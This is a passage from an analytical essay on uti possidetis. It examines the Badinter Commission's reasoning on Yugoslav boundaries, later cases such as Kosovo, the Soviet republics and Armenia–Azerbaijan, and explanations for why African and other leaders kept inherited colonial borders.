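For the general principle, the Commission relied on the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in the case between Burkina Faso and Mali. It quoted the Court's statement that uti possidetis is logically connected with obtaining independence "wherever it occurs", and that its purpose is to protect new states from "fratricidal struggles". It left out the rest of the Court's sentence, "provoked by the challenging of frontiers following the withdrawal of the administering power".

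An administering power is a colonial ruler, and no colonial ruler was withdrawing from Croatia. Critics such as the Australian lawyer Peter Radan, whose arguments Vidmar reports, add that the same paragraph begins by referring to decolonisation. On this reading, the judges of 1986 called the principle general only because it applied to Africa as well as to Spanish America. Craven points out that when the judges returned to the subject a page later, they wrote "decolonization", not "independence".

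The critics have the better reading of the judgment. The court also didn't need the statement to decide the case, because Burkina Faso and Mali had a written agreement. The judges had no reason to think about federations, so a phrase such as "wherever it occurs" is weak authority for applying the rule to a federation.

The Commission may still have been right to extend the principle. Courts often extend a rule to a case its makers did not foresee if the reason for the rule applies there too. The danger of neighbours fighting over an unsettled line was at least as great in Yugoslavia as in West Africa. But the Commission should have said that it was extending the rule and explained why, instead of writing as though the Court had already extended it. Marc Weller, in a review that Radan quotes, thought the opinions rested on "the shallowest legal reasoning".

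#### The other half of article 5

The judges added that the principle applied "all the more readily" because of the second and fourth paragraphs of article 5 of the Yugoslav constitution of 1974. Under the second, nobody could change a republic's territory without its consent, and under the fourth, the boundaries between republics could change only by agreement between them.

The first and third paragraphs are less helpful to Croatia. The first describes the territory of Yugoslavia as a single whole made up of the republics' territories. The third forbids any change to Yugoslavia's frontiers without the consent of all the republics and both provinces. When Slovenia left, Yugoslavia's frontier moved from the Alps to the edge of Croatia, and Serbia had not agreed to the change.

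The Commission could not easily have dismissed these two paragraphs as protecting a federation that no longer worked, because the second and fourth paragraphs belonged to the same federation's constitution. In Opinion 1, the judges had also called constitutional provisions "mere facts" when deciding whether Yugoslavia still existed, so some of those provisions can hardly have become binding law six weeks later.

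Article 5 is much more useful as evidence of what kind of boundaries these were. France abolished Upper Volta in 1932 and divided it among its neighbours without consulting the people there. Yugoslavia's central government could not have taken territory from Croatia without its consent. The republics' boundaries were therefore closer to international frontiers than most colonial boundaries had been. If uti possidetis can turn a French district limit into a frontier, it is odd to deny that it can do the same for a line with stronger legal protection.

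#### The ban on force

No state disputed the last principle, but, as in the invented valley, it does not show where the frontier ran before the soldiers came. The United Nations Charter also did not obviously apply to fighting inside Yugoslavia, because it forbids states to use force against other states.

Ratner (1996), in *Drawing a Better Line*, suggests that this explains the whole opinion. In a passage that Vidmar quotes, he says the Commission seems to have assumed that only international frontiers, protected by the Charter, could stop one republic from attacking another. If he is right, the judges started from the ban on force and chose a boundary rule that would make it apply.

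### Would any other line have rewarded force?

The remaining case for Opinion 3 is mainly a policy argument, and its defenders make it better than the Commission did. Malcolm Shaw, in a passage that Vidmar quotes, asks what would have replaced the republics' boundaries. One possibility was effective control, under which each side keeps what its army holds. That would have made the use of force "the inexorable first step". The other was self-determination for every group that claimed it, and nobody could have predicted which groups would qualify or how much land each would get.

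Pellet also thought Europeans would be foolish to give up a principle that former colonies had been wise to adopt. He went too far when he called the principle a peremptory norm, because states cannot contract out of such a norm, and the Commission allowed them to change the inherited boundaries by agreement. He was describing territorial integrity, which he did not distinguish from uti possidetis.

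Shaw's argument is convincing against letting armies decide boundaries, but less so against negotiating them. The Commission allowed changes by agreement, but a republic that will get its whole territory by default has little reason to offer any. David Owen, who became one of the Community's mediators in 1992, later complained that the refusal to make internal borders negotiable had put peacemaking in "a straitjacket". Ratner and Radan both cite this complaint. Owen opposed a blanket ban, but he did not want boundaries in permanent flux either.

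Ratner's case for redrawing begins with the claim that governments set frontiers to separate states and peoples, but set internal boundaries to unify and govern a single state. People who accept a boundary as the edge of a province have not agreed to let it become the edge of their country. He therefore wanted governments and mediators to consider whether a better line was available instead of automatically making the internal boundary a frontier.

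Anyone who did this would have to ask how old a line was, who had drawn it and why, and whether the states on each side could function. These questions would be reasonable if a commission had several years and a ceasefire in which to answer them. In January 1992 the parties were unlikely to agree on any of the answers, and each would have tried to improve its position on the ground in the meantime. The proposal seems most useful before a federation breaks up, when its members still have some reason to bargain.

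Craven agrees that the republics' boundaries were probably the best choice in the short term, but he objects that the Commission used a rule about boundaries to decide who could become a state. It presumed that the six republics were states and refused to presume the same of the Serb territories inside Croatia and Bosnia.

He also sees no logical place for the rule to stop. If it applies to every case of independence, it could apply again when part of a republic breaks away, and a district boundary inside Croatia could become a frontier. The two provinces, like the republics, had boundaries that nobody could move without their consent, so the Commission could not have justified stopping at the republics on that ground.

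Radan, in *The Break up of Yugoslavia and International Law*, finds no principled legal basis for turning the internal boundaries into international frontiers. Vidmar thinks the Commission was right to keep the boundaries because most of them were old and separated peoples with distinct identities, unlike the lines colonial powers drew through Africa. In his view, it invoked uti possidetis only to make its decision appear to rest on a well-known principle.

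His explanation works well for Slovenia but badly for the boundary between Croatia and Serbia, one of the two that Serbia had asked about, because officials had to draw a new line there in 1945. Bosnia's border was ancient, but it separated Bosnia's Serbs only from other Serbs. Age also doesn't settle which old line to use, since Serbia had different borders before and after the Balkan wars.

#### The argument moves to Québec

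The dispute soon had practical consequences in Québec. In 1992 five international lawyers, including Pellet and Shaw, advised a department of the province's government that an independent Québec would keep its provincial boundaries. These included northern land that Canada had added to the province in 1912, much of it home to indigenous peoples. The lawyers wrote that Canadian law protected the boundaries until independence and international law would protect them afterwards, with no gap between the two because independence happens in an instant.

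Canada's minister for intergovernmental affairs, Stéphane Dion, replied in 1997 that no rule of international law protected Québec's territory without also protecting Canada's. The lawyers' reasoning is neat, but a province normally needs its parent state's consent to leave, and the parent state can ask for land in return.

Critics also warned that Yugoslavia's example would give governments a reason not to create federal units, since a unit's boundary could become an international border if the unit seceded. Radan gives the example of Turkey, which rejected proposals for a Turkish–Kurdish federation because it saw federation as a first step towards secession.

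Later practice does not settle whether the rule applies beyond decolonisation. Most new states since 1991 have kept an old boundary, but usually because they agreed to, as the Czechs and Slovaks did, or because it had once been a frontier, as Eritrea's had. The commission that fixed the boundary between Eritrea and Ethiopia in 2002 did not mention uti possidetis. Bartoš calls it a logical fallacy to count every internal boundary that becomes a frontier as an application of the rule. States could also keep a boundary out of habit, or because it is the only one they can agree on.

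### Kosovo, the province that did not qualify

Kosovo became an autonomous province of Serbia after the war, and the 1974 constitution gave it its own governing bodies. According to the introductory note in Wikisource's *Constitution of Yugoslavia (1974)*, the assemblies of the republics and of both provinces approved the text. The Commission relied on two paragraphs of Article 5 for the republics, and the same paragraphs protected the provinces' territory. By that test, the case for making Kosovo's boundary a frontier was as good as the case for Croatia's.

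Serbia's leadership under Slobodan Milošević unconstitutionally suspended Kosovo's autonomy in 1989. Albanian members of the dissolved assembly first proclaimed a republic within Yugoslavia, then sought independence as the federation collapsed. They reported that 87 per cent of voters took part in an unofficial referendum in September 1991 and that nearly all voted in favour. Only Albania recognised the result.

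The Commission's opinions dealt with republics, and Kosovo was a province. The usual justification for this limit is that Yugoslav doctrine treated the republics as the homes of its constituent nations and classed Albanians as a "nationality", a group whose main homeland lay elsewhere. That argument concerns which peoples may have a state, and it gives no reason to think that Kosovo's boundary was less definite or less protected than Croatia's.

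Applied strictly, Opinion 3 placed Kosovo inside Serbia's inherited frontier, which could change only with Serbia's consent. Kosovo declared independence without that consent in February 2008, after almost nine years under United Nations administration. Its frontier nevertheless came from an old internal boundary. In 2007, the United Nations envoy Martti Ahtisaari had proposed defining Kosovo by the province's boundaries as they stood on 31 December 1988, with a later adjustment on the Macedonian side. That date was just before Serbia removed the province's autonomy.

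Uti possidetis can thus support either side, depending on which date and unit are chosen. Serbia can cite the republic's boundary of 1991–92, and Kosovo the province's boundary of 1988. Craven foresaw this difficulty in 1996, when he saw nothing to stop the rule from being applied again inside a republic. The difficulty could arise a third time within Kosovo, since Serbs in the north reject its government much as Kosovo's Albanians rejected Serbia's.

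In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not broken international law. The court did not decide whether Kosovo was a state, so it did not need to decide which boundary counted. *Virtues of Bright Lines* treats the recognitions of 1991–92 and the growing acceptance of Kosovo's declaration as a challenge to the limits that states had observed during the Cold War.

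### The Soviet republics chose their own rule

The Soviet Union broke up at almost the same time, and its fifteen republics also became states within their existing boundaries, though no commission told them to. On 8 December 1991 Russia, Ukraine and Belarus signed an agreement at Minsk in which they acknowledged one another's territorial integrity and existing borders. Later that month most of the other republics joined them at Alma-Ata, then the capital of Kazakhstan, in a declaration that recognised "each other's territorial integrity and the inviolability of existing borders".

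Neither text mentions uti possidetis. The result is the same as under Opinion 3, but it rests on the signatures of the states concerned, so nobody has to show that a colonial rule applied to them. In this respect the declaration resembles the pledge African leaders made at Cairo in 1964. It also shares that pledge's defect of not specifying where any particular border runs.

Some of the Soviet Union's internal boundaries were younger than Yugoslavia's. Ratner mentions two large transfers of land between republics, Crimea from Russia to Ukraine in 1954 and part of Kazakhstan to Uzbekistan in 1963. He also notes that the Soviet republic of Moldavia combined Bessarabia, which the Soviet Union took from Romania under its 1939 pact with Germany, with a strip across the Dniester that had belonged to Ukraine. These examples count against Vidmar's view that frontiers after 1991 generally had a long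 history. The republics kept the recent boundaries as well as the old ones. Russia accepted the boundary that left Crimea in Ukraine, although it annexed the peninsula in 2014.

In the Soviet Union, as in Yugoslavia, only the top-level units became states. Vidmar lists 21 autonomous republics inside the larger ones, among them Abkhazia in Georgia and what is now Chechnya in Russia, and none of them gained general recognition. Under a Soviet law on secession, if a republic voted to leave, the peoples of its autonomous republics would have voted separately, and the departing state might have lost land. The law was never applied, but it is an example of a federation planning for its break-up without treating inherited boundaries as fixed. By 1991, the republics' leaders had no interest in a rule that might shrink their territory.

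Estonia and Latvia considered themselves the same states that the Soviet Union had annexed in 1940, so they claimed the frontiers they had before that year. Russia insisted on the Soviet administrative lines, which Latvia accepted in a 2007 treaty with Russia.

Armenia and Azerbaijan joined the Alma-Ata declaration while fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region that had been autonomous within Soviet Azerbaijan. Under the rule for republics, the region belonged to Azerbaijan. Armenian forces held it and much of the surrounding land for most of the next three decades. Azerbaijan took the last of the region in September 2023, and almost all of the Armenians living there fled.

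On 8 August 2025 the two countries' foreign ministers initialled a peace agreement in Washington. In its first article they confirmed that the boundaries between the Soviet republics had become the international borders of the independent states, and undertook to respect them. This is close to a textbook statement of uti possidetis juris, though the article again doesn't use the term. The ministers left the exact line to a later agreement between their border commissions.

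The ministers initialled the text, which settled its wording but did not bind their governments, which still had to sign and ratify it. At the time, Azerbaijan was refusing to sign until Armenia changed its constitution, whose preamble refers to a declaration that mentions union with Nagorno-Karabakh.

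## Why rival leaders accepted lines they had not drawn

When Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled their agreement in 2025, they agreed to keep a boundary that Soviet officials had left them. African leaders made a similar choice at Cairo in 1964. These decisions look very strange only if foreigners placed the lines more or less at random.

### How arbitrary were the lines?

In the popular account, European diplomats divided Africa at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, using rulers and bad maps. Jackson and Rosberg (1982), in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, held a milder version of this view. They called the African state "a novel and arbitrary political unit" and thought that few colonies had matched an older African polity, with Zanzibar and Basutoland among the exceptions.

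Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, traced the history of all 107 borders on the final colonial map. By 1887 the colonial powers had drawn a first version of 31 per cent of them and the final version of only 7 per cent. The median border got its first version in 1891 and its last major change in 1908. In the meantime, officials learned a good deal about the land because this helped them support their own governments' claims. The powers accepted that a treaty with an African ruler gave them a claim to everything he governed, so each government tried to show that its own treaty partners ruled a large area and its competitors' partners a small one.

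In 1885, British agents signed a treaty with the caliph of Sokoto, in what is now northern Nigeria. France agreed in 1890 that Britain should have whatever "fairly belongs to the Kingdom of Sokoto". Neither side knew how far the kingdom extended, so they drew a straight line from the Niger River to Lake Chad. French officials then learned that Maradi and Zinder, on the British side of the line, had never submitted to Sokoto. In 1904 the two governments adopted a new border that followed towns and roads, passed 15 kilometres south of Maradi, and left both places to France.

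Paine and colleagues concluded that an older political frontier had directly affected 66 of the 107 borders, or 62 per cent. A precolonial African state was involved in 47 of those cases. The others included white settlements, Ottoman territories and the grazing lands of nomads. Rivers, lakes and watersheds were the main feature of 63 per cent of the borders, and straight lines were the main feature of the other 37 per cent. An earlier, often repeated estimate was that 80 per cent of African borders followed lines of latitude and longitude. Straight lines are the main feature of 78 per cent of borders in the deserts and 24 per cent elsewhere.

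The same researchers divided the continent into about 10,000 squares, each roughly 55 kilometres across, and checked which contained a border in 1960. After they allowed for geography and other factors, a square on the edge of a precolonial state had a 23.8 per cent chance of containing a border, compared with 14.2 per cent for other squares. For a square wholly inside such a state, the chance fell from 16.0 to 6.6 per cent.

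The figure of 62 per cent is less certain than the results for the squares because it depends on the researchers' judgement about what influenced each border. Counting borders also gives a long border across the Sahara the same weight as a short one along a river. But the two methods agree, and they rule out the idea that Europeans ignored African politics altogether. Even specialists have exaggerated this disregard. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst published a correction for attributing that view to Saadia Touval, who had written only that disregard of local circumstances was "not universal". The geographer Michel Foucher, in *African Borders*, treats the arbitrariness of the borders as one of several received ideas about the continent.

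These findings concern where colonial borders ran, not which peoples they enclosed. A border could follow the limit of an old kingdom and still enclose dozens of other peoples, so Jackson and Rosberg may also be right. Paine and colleagues accept that colonial borders split many ethnic groups and forced others with no common history into one country. The split groups usually had no state of their own. After the First World War, a plan to divide Germany's East African colony cut the region of Gisaka off from Rwanda. Rwanda's king, the Belgians and the Catholic Church protested, and the powers moved the border to the Kagera River. The powers also discussed reuniting the Ewe of West Africa, but left that border in place because the Ewe had no political frontier that a new line could follow.

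Few Africans had a vote on any of this, though that was not unique to Africa. Ayissi's *The Politics of Frozen State Borders in Postcolonial Africa* cites Foucher's estimate that less than 2 per cent of the borders drawn in twentieth-century Europe came from a plebiscite.

The leaders who met at Cairo had therefore inherited lines with some history, but many still wanted different ones. Many leaders also wanted different lines in the Spanish American republics, which often had no agreed line at all, and in the Yugoslav republics, where most of the lines were old. Scholars have offered five main explanations for why such leaders kept the lines they inherited.

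### Every ruler had something to lose

Touval and Herbst both emphasised that African rulers were vulnerable to the same kind of claims they could make against their neighbours. Almost any ruler could find people across the border who spoke the language of some group at home, but also governed people whom a neighbour could claim for the same reason. A ruler who argued that borders should follow ethnic lines therefore strengthened his neighbours' claims against him. If he feared losing land more than he hoped to gain it, he was better off if nobody argued for redrawing borders.

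African leaders gave this reason openly. President Philibert Tsiranana of Madagascar told the Addis Ababa conference in 1963 that if race, religion or language set the boundaries, "a few States in Africa would be blotted out from the map". A year later at Cairo, President Sourou-Migan Apithy of Dahomey argued for leaving the boundaries alone because neighbours could contest every colonial boundary in Africa.

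Kenya supported the pledge even though Jomo Kenyatta disliked the borders. According to Ayissi, he told the Cairo summit that they were among the most regrettable legacies of colonialism and should follow the distribution of ethnic groups. Redrawing them that way would have transferred much of Kenya's north-east to Somalia. At Addis Ababa, Kenya's delegation had already told the country's Somalis that they were "perfectly free to leave us and our territory". Yusuf adds that most of the states that supported the pledge had boundary disputes with one another. Algeria had an unusually clear interest in the pledge. Besides Morocco's claim, *The Organization of African Unity and African Borders* mentions a Tunisian claim to other parts of the Algerian Sahara.

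Herbst (2000), in *The Challenge of State-Building in Africa*, argues that the borders were an asset to weak governments, though they are usually seen as a burden. Sub-Saharan Africa had 13.6 people per square kilometre in 1975, about the density Europe had reached in 1500. Policing scattered villages far from the capital was expensive, and many governments never really managed it, which left rulers exposed. European kings had fortified their frontiers because they expected their neighbours to attack. African rulers could avoid that expense if they and their neighbours agreed to treat the line on the map as the limit of each other's authority.

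The main objection to the vulnerability explanation is that governments at risk of secession have often acted against their neighbours. Rebels from Katanga invaded Zaire from Angola in 1977 and again in 1978, while Angola was fighting its own civil war. In *Explaining the International Relations of Secessionist Conflicts*, Saideman compares vulnerability with a rival explanation, ethnic ties. On that account, a government helps the side that shares an identity with its supporters, even if it has separatists at home.

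This is a serious problem for the idea that shared exposure produces good neighbours. It is less serious for the narrower claim about borders, because a government can shelter rebels who want to take over a neighbouring state and still claim none of that state's land.

### What a quarrel is worth

A simple calculation shows how much exposure to loss contributes to leaders' acceptance of inherited borders. Suppose two neighbouring states each hold territory worth 100 and claim 10 of the other's. If one state contests the border, both claims are opened, and it has a 50 per cent chance of winning each. Fighting uses up resources worth 6. The government also runs a 10 per cent risk of losing everything through a coup, collapse or conquest.

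The expected gain of 5 and the expected loss of 5 cancel out. Fighting subtracts 6, and the risk to the state's whole territory subtracts 10 on average. Contesting the border is therefore worth 0 − 6 − 10 = −16, so the state does better to leave it alone.

A state that claims 40 and faces no claim expects to win 20. Its expected net gain from refusing the line is 20 − 6 − 10 = +4, so it refuses. The table adds two cases that separate the effect of exposure from the effect of size.

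| Land claimed | Claim faced | Expected change in land | Cost of fighting | Risk of losing everything | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −6 | −10 | −16 |
| 10 | None | +5 | −6 | −10 | −11 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | −6 | −10 | −16 |
| 40 | None | +20 | −6 | −10 | +4 |

A state with a small claim should not press it, even if no other state claims any of its territory. Of the 16 points it would lose by pressing the claim, only 5 come from its exposure to other states' claims, and the rest come from the danger and expense of a war. Exposure matters much more for a state with a large claim, because it turns a small gain into a heavy loss. With these numbers, an unexposed state breaks even at a claim of 32.

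The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out many factors. Rulers may care more about staying in office than about land, for instance, and land in a thinly populated region may be worth little. Herbst points out that armies in precolonial Africa mostly fought to capture people and cattle, since land was plentiful.

The calculation also assumes that a government that makes a claim will face one in return. That is plausible between two neighbours but less so across a continent. Ghana could have claimed part of Togo without any obvious effect on Nigeria's borders. Each government would like the others to follow the rule while it makes one exception for itself, and their shared vulnerability to claims does not prevent that on its own.

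### A gap would let outsiders in

Governments may also have kept the lines because they feared outside powers more than they feared each other. This explanation applies only where an outsider is looking for an opportunity that ownerless land or a quarrel between neighbours would provide. It fits Spanish America well, since the republics had unoccupied land to protect and the Lima congress met under the threat of a Spanish expedition.

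African leaders worried that the Cold War would divide them. Their governments had already taken opposite sides when the Congo fell apart in 1960. In December of that year, twelve French-speaking states met at Brazzaville and accused certain African governments of helping the rival blocs to recolonise the Congo. The group that met at Casablanca the next month supported Patrice Lumumba, the country's deposed prime minister. At a conference in 1963, Modibo Keita of Mali warned that a continent split into antagonistic groups would be fertile ground for the Cold War, and he called for complete respect for the colonial frontiers.

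A fear of outsiders doesn't lead to any particular border policy. Nkrumah had the same fear and used it to argue for union. Somalia's leaders thought it short-sighted to avoid contentious questions for the sake of unity.

African governments also invited foreign intervention when it suited them. President Mobutu of Zaire asked Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States for help against the Katangan rebels, and Ethiopia and Angola relied on Cuban soldiers. Jackson and Rosberg found that uninvited intervention was rare up to 1982, and that most of it came from South Africa, Rhodesia and Portugal, which were already outcasts. They counted two exceptions, both by France, in Gabon in 1964 and the Central African Republic in 1979. It is hard to say whether the other powers stayed away because they respected borders or because they had little interest in taking land.

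An outsider can also make a claim more attractive by arming the state that makes it. In the calculation above, if a quarrel raises the risk of losing everything from 10 to 15 per cent, the state with a claim of 40 expects 20 − 6 − 15 = −1 and gives up. But if the risk stays at 10 per cent and a foreign ally's weapons raise the state's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, it expects 28 − 6 − 10 = +12. The Soviet Union, for example, armed Somalia for years before Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977.

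### An old line saves bargaining

Two neighbours can usually think of many borders that both would prefer to a war. They still have to agree on one, and each is reluctant to give way in case the other asks for more. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that people in this position look for a *focal point*, an option they converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious. He asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two of them could not communicate, and many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station.

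An inherited boundary can serve the same purpose. Both governments know about it, and each knows that the other does. It also lets a government refuse a demand without judging the demand's merits.

This helps explain why a state might refuse to give up land even when the calculation favours a deal. A state that claims 40 and faces no claim expects to gain only 4 from a fight, while its neighbour expects to lose 20 + 6 + 10 = 36. Both would be better off if the neighbour handed over land worth 10. Ethiopia never made Somalia such an offer, and one likely reason is that other claimants would have noticed. If it had given way once on grounds of ethnicity, it would have had no obvious point at which to refuse further claims.

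Europeans had solved the same problem in much the same way. Paine and colleagues think colonial negotiators kept returning to lakes, rivers and the limits of African states because both sides could recognise them. At Cairo, Albert Margai, the prime minister of Sierra Leone, proposed keeping the colonial borders in principle and leaving neighbours to agree later on how to mark them on the ground. This would have saved the leaders from negotiating dozens of borders in one week.

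In *Borders in dispute*, Boonen (2015) objects that governments have not always seen the existing line as the obvious choice. After the First World War, peacemakers in Europe and the Near East drew new boundaries for military, economic and ethnic reasons, although old ones were available. Spanish American leaders also chose which colonial units to base their borders on, and some settled their borders with Brazil according to who possessed the land. Boonen thinks diplomats came to prefer existing boundaries largely because of the violence that followed the partitions of India and Palestine along ethnic lines.

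This is a good objection to any claim that old lines attract agreement automatically. Yugoslavia had several sets of old lines, and people who knew all of them still disagreed about whether Kosovo's should count. The objection is weaker against the more modest claim that neighbours need some common reference and that the last administrative map is often the best one they have, though Brazil and its neighbours had no such map.

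Many of the lines were also hard to find. Ayissi cites Foucher's finding that 41 per cent of African borders had still not been marked on the ground by 1988. Governments could avoid one large negotiation by agreeing to keep "the colonial border" without knowing exactly where it was, then settle its location in smaller negotiations or leave it to surveyors or judges.

### Capitals, offices and salaries

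By independence, most colonies had a capital, a treasury, a police force and people who were about to run them. Those people had an interest in keeping the colony intact. Many would have lost their posts in a merger with a neighbour, and a partition would have left some of them outside the country they expected to run.

The nationalist movements were mainly urban. Herbst quotes Aristide Zolberg's description of them as "creatures with a relatively large head in the capital" and rudimentary limbs. By 1900, colonial governments had put 28 of their 44 capitals on the coast, where ships could reach them.

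Control of a capital city could be very profitable. Jackson and Rosberg write that in many African countries the economy simply supported the political class, and they cite an estimate that Zaire's elite misappropriated as much as 60 per cent of the national budget. Rulers had reason to defend that control, since soldiers carried out more than 41 successful coups in 22 countries between 1958 and the summer of 1981.

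The best evidence comes from failed mergers. In June 1960, fifteen independent states discussed Nkrumah's proposal for a union at Addis Ababa and rejected it, because their leaders did not want to give up sovereignty they had just gained. The Mali Federation broke up that August. Jackson and Rosberg think French West Africa could have become one state if Africans had been able to agree on it. Boonen says African leaders had less freedom than this implies, because they could not choose which units became states in the 1960s, whereas Spanish American leaders had been able to. The 1960 conference supports Jackson and Rosberg on the narrower point that leaders who already had a state did not want to merge it.

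Leaders also had a reason of principle to accept the lines. Jackson and Rosberg note that nationalists could free Africa only one colony at a time, so each colony gained some legitimacy as the place where its people had become free. Keita told the Addis Ababa conference that colonialism had divided Africa but had also "permitted nations to be born". He was no doubt sincere, but the argument also suited the people who were about to govern those nations.

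Rulers' interest in keeping their offices explains why they refused to merge their states, but not why they did not try to enlarge them. More land would have brought more taxpayers and more posts to hand out. Herbst's account of empty countryside partly explains their restraint, because a remote district could easily cost more to govern than it paid in taxes. That reasoning does not hold for land with oil, copper or a port.

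The explanation does not easily account for Kosovo either, since the province had its own assembly and officials but did not become a state in 1991. It fits Spanish America better. The officials and lawyers of Quito and Guatemala had served their own courts and treasuries long before independence, and several of the new republics grew up around towns like these. But Popayán and Cartagena became provincial cities in Colombia despite writing their own constitutions.

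### Recognition for those who accepted

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as an organisation that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate force in its territory. Jackson and Rosberg point out that in 1981 the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda could not claim such a monopoly, yet nobody proposed to stop treating these countries as states. They conclude that the countries remained states because other governments recognised them.

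Recognition brings a seat at the United Nations, loans, aid, and the right to buy weapons and ask for foreign troops. If outsiders give these benefits only to governments that keep the inherited boundaries, an ambitious leader does better to work within them. Buganda, a kingdom within Uganda, declared independence in 1960, while Uganda was still a British protectorate, and no state recognised it. South Africa created the "homeland" of Transkei, which had about as much of a working government as some recognised African states, but only South Africa treated it as a country. Neighbouring Lesotho was just as dependent on South Africa's economy but had full rights as a state because Britain had ruled it separately.

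A regional politician who expects no recognition for a new state has a strong reason to seek a ministry in the existing capital instead, which may also help explain why so few regions have tried to break away. Ba, in *(Re)Drawing the African Map*, discusses the argument that Africa has a "secessionist deficit", meaning fewer separatist movements than its divisions would suggest. Ba accepts the observation but criticises scholars who use it to recommend more secession.

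Jackson and Rosberg argue that events in the Horn of Africa in 1977 support the same conclusion. When Somalia seized the Ogaden, the Soviet Union stopped supporting Somalia and sent arms to Ethiopia. With Cuban help, Ethiopia's army drove the Somalis out, but it did not then invade Somalia. But the Soviet Union also had other reasons to switch sides. Ethiopia was much larger than Somalia, and its new military rulers had declared themselves socialists.

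#### The European Community's conditions

The European Community made the clearest offer of recognition in return for accepting boundaries. On 16 December 1991, its foreign ministers adopted guidelines for recognising new states in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Applicants had to respect all existing frontiers, which they could change only peacefully and by agreement. They also had to guarantee minority rights and accept commitments on democracy and disarmament. The ministers said they would not recognise any entity that resulted from aggression.

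In a second declaration that day, they invited Yugoslavia's republics to apply by 23 December. Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia-Herzegovina and Macedonia applied, but Serbia and Montenegro did not. By inviting only republics, the Community had in effect chosen which units could become states before the Badinter Commission gave its opinion on their boundaries.

It is harder to show that the offer made anyone accept a boundary they disliked. Slovenia did not want to change its own. Croatia wanted to keep all of its republic's territory and would have asked for the same line without the offer. Bosnia's border is a better test, because Croatia's president, Franjo Tuđman, was interested in dividing Bosnia. His government recognised Bosnia in April 1992 and did not formally claim its land, though Croatian troops fought there the following year. The prospect of recognition seems to have affected Croatia's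 public claims more than its army's actions.

The Community did not apply its own conditions consistently, either. Saideman notes that its members were divided and that Germany pressed for quick recognition of Croatia and Slovenia. Germany recognised both on 23 December, before the Commission had reported. The Commission then found that Macedonia met the conditions but that Croatia's law on minorities fell short. In January 1992 the Community recognised Croatia anyway and left Macedonia waiting because Greece objected to its name. A government that accepted its old boundary therefore could not be sure of recognition, but the four applicants knew they would not get it if they refused.

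Explaining the African case by outside recognition also risks circular reasoning, because outsiders supported the colonial borders partly at the request of African governments. Nearly all the governments at Cairo in July 1964 already had international recognition and seats at the United Nations, so they did not make the pledge to get them. Recognition is a much better explanation for the failure of Buganda and Biafra than for the decision of Kenya and Nigeria to sign.

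### What the refusers had in common

Most of the evidence so far comes from leaders who accepted the lines, and several explanations fit their decisions equally well. The governments that refused are more informative, because an explanation should also account for why they refused.

| Refuser | What it stood to gain or keep | Comparable claims against it | Did its statehood depend on accepting? |
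|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | The Ogaden, northern Kenya, French Somaliland | Few | No |
| Morocco | Mauritania, part of the Algerian Sahara | Few | No |
| Serbia | Serb areas of Croatia and Bosnia | Kosovo | Its leaders thought not |
| Brazil | Land its settlers already held | Many, if the old treaties counted | No |

Somalia and Morocco fit the idea of shared exposure well. Most of Somalia's people were Somalis, so a map based on ethnicity would have given it a great deal of land and taken very little away. Morocco based its claim on the extent of an older kingdom, and none of its neighbours could make a historical claim nearly as large. In the calculation, both resemble the state that claims 40 and faces no claims itself.

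Their behaviour at Cairo fits too. Yusuf says they voted against the pledge, but Ayissi says they reserved their positions and declared that the resolution did not apply to existing disputes. If Ayissi is right, they had not rejected the rule for other states. A government with a large claim and little to lose would benefit from a rule that bound its neighbours but exempted its own case. Morocco had already signed the Casablanca charter of 1961, which promised to protect the signatories' territorial integrity. It could sign without contradicting its claim to Mauritania because it counted Mauritania as part of its own territory.

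Serbia fits this explanation less well. Its leaders wanted Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia to decide which state they lived in, but denied the same choice to the Albanians of Kosovo. A government this vulnerable to secession at home should have preferred to leave all the lines alone.

Serbia did not accept the inherited boundaries, probably because it expected to win. By late 1991 the federal army had come largely under Serbian control, and Serbia's police already held Kosovo. Suppose a state claims 40, faces a claim of 10, and expects to win each contest 80 per cent of the time. On average it gains 32 from its own claim and loses 2 to the other. Subtracting the usual 16 for fighting leaves a net gain of 14. A government with a strong enough army can ignore its own exposure to claims, so such exposure explains why states accept boundaries only when they are roughly similar in strength or all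 too weak to be confident of winning.

Brazil rejected a rule based on legal title but was content with the territory that states actually held. The treaty of 1777 would have exposed it to claims along much of its western border, while a rule of possession exposed it to very few. A government's exposure to claims therefore seems to affect which rule it prefers as well as whether it wants one. Fear of outsiders can explain why Brazil joined its neighbours in denying that South America had ownerless land, but not why it rejected their rule for dividing the land among themselves.

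All four refusers had capitals and offices, but so did every state that accepted, so these do not help to tell the two groups apart. The convenience of an existing line does not help either, at least for Serbia and Somalia, whose governments knew where the disputed lines were supposed to run and objected to them for that reason. An existing line can serve as a focal point for two governments that both want to settle, but it does little to persuade a government that expects to gain by fighting.

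The last column of the table partly supports the argument from recognition. None of the four needed to accept a line to become a state. Somalia had joined the United Nations in 1960, Morocco in 1956, and Brazil had been independent for decades. Serbia's leaders maintained that Yugoslavia still existed, so they saw little use in the Community's offer. They misjudged the consequences of refusing it. In September 1992 the General Assembly decided that Serbia and Montenegro could not simply keep Yugoslavia's seat, and they did not get one until 2000. But Kenya and Algeria did not need recognition in 1964 either, and they supported the pledge. Secure statehood may have made refusal possible, but the four must also have had some other reason to refuse.

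### Which explanation fits which region

Fear of outside powers best explains why Spanish American leaders accepted colonial boundaries. The republics were most enthusiastic about these boundaries when they felt threatened from Europe. The desire for recognition explains little, since the United States began to recognise the republics in 1822 and Britain in the mid-1820s, before they had settled their boundaries. Among themselves, the republics mainly used the old colonial units to put off a difficult negotiation. Boonen observes that they treated the resulting boundaries as alterable and regularly adjusted them. This makes sense if the principle was meant mainly for outsiders and gave neighbours a convenient starting point.

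Shared exposure to border claims best explains the African pledge. The leaders gave it as their reason, most supporters had border disputes, and the two main objectors made large claims but faced few themselves. Herbst's point about weak control of the countryside strengthens this explanation, because a ruler who could barely police his border districts had good reason to fear a war over them. Existing states then held back would-be new states, which had made no pledge, mainly by refusing to recognize them. Officials' wish to keep their posts probably did more to defeat Nkrumah's union than to preserve any particular border.

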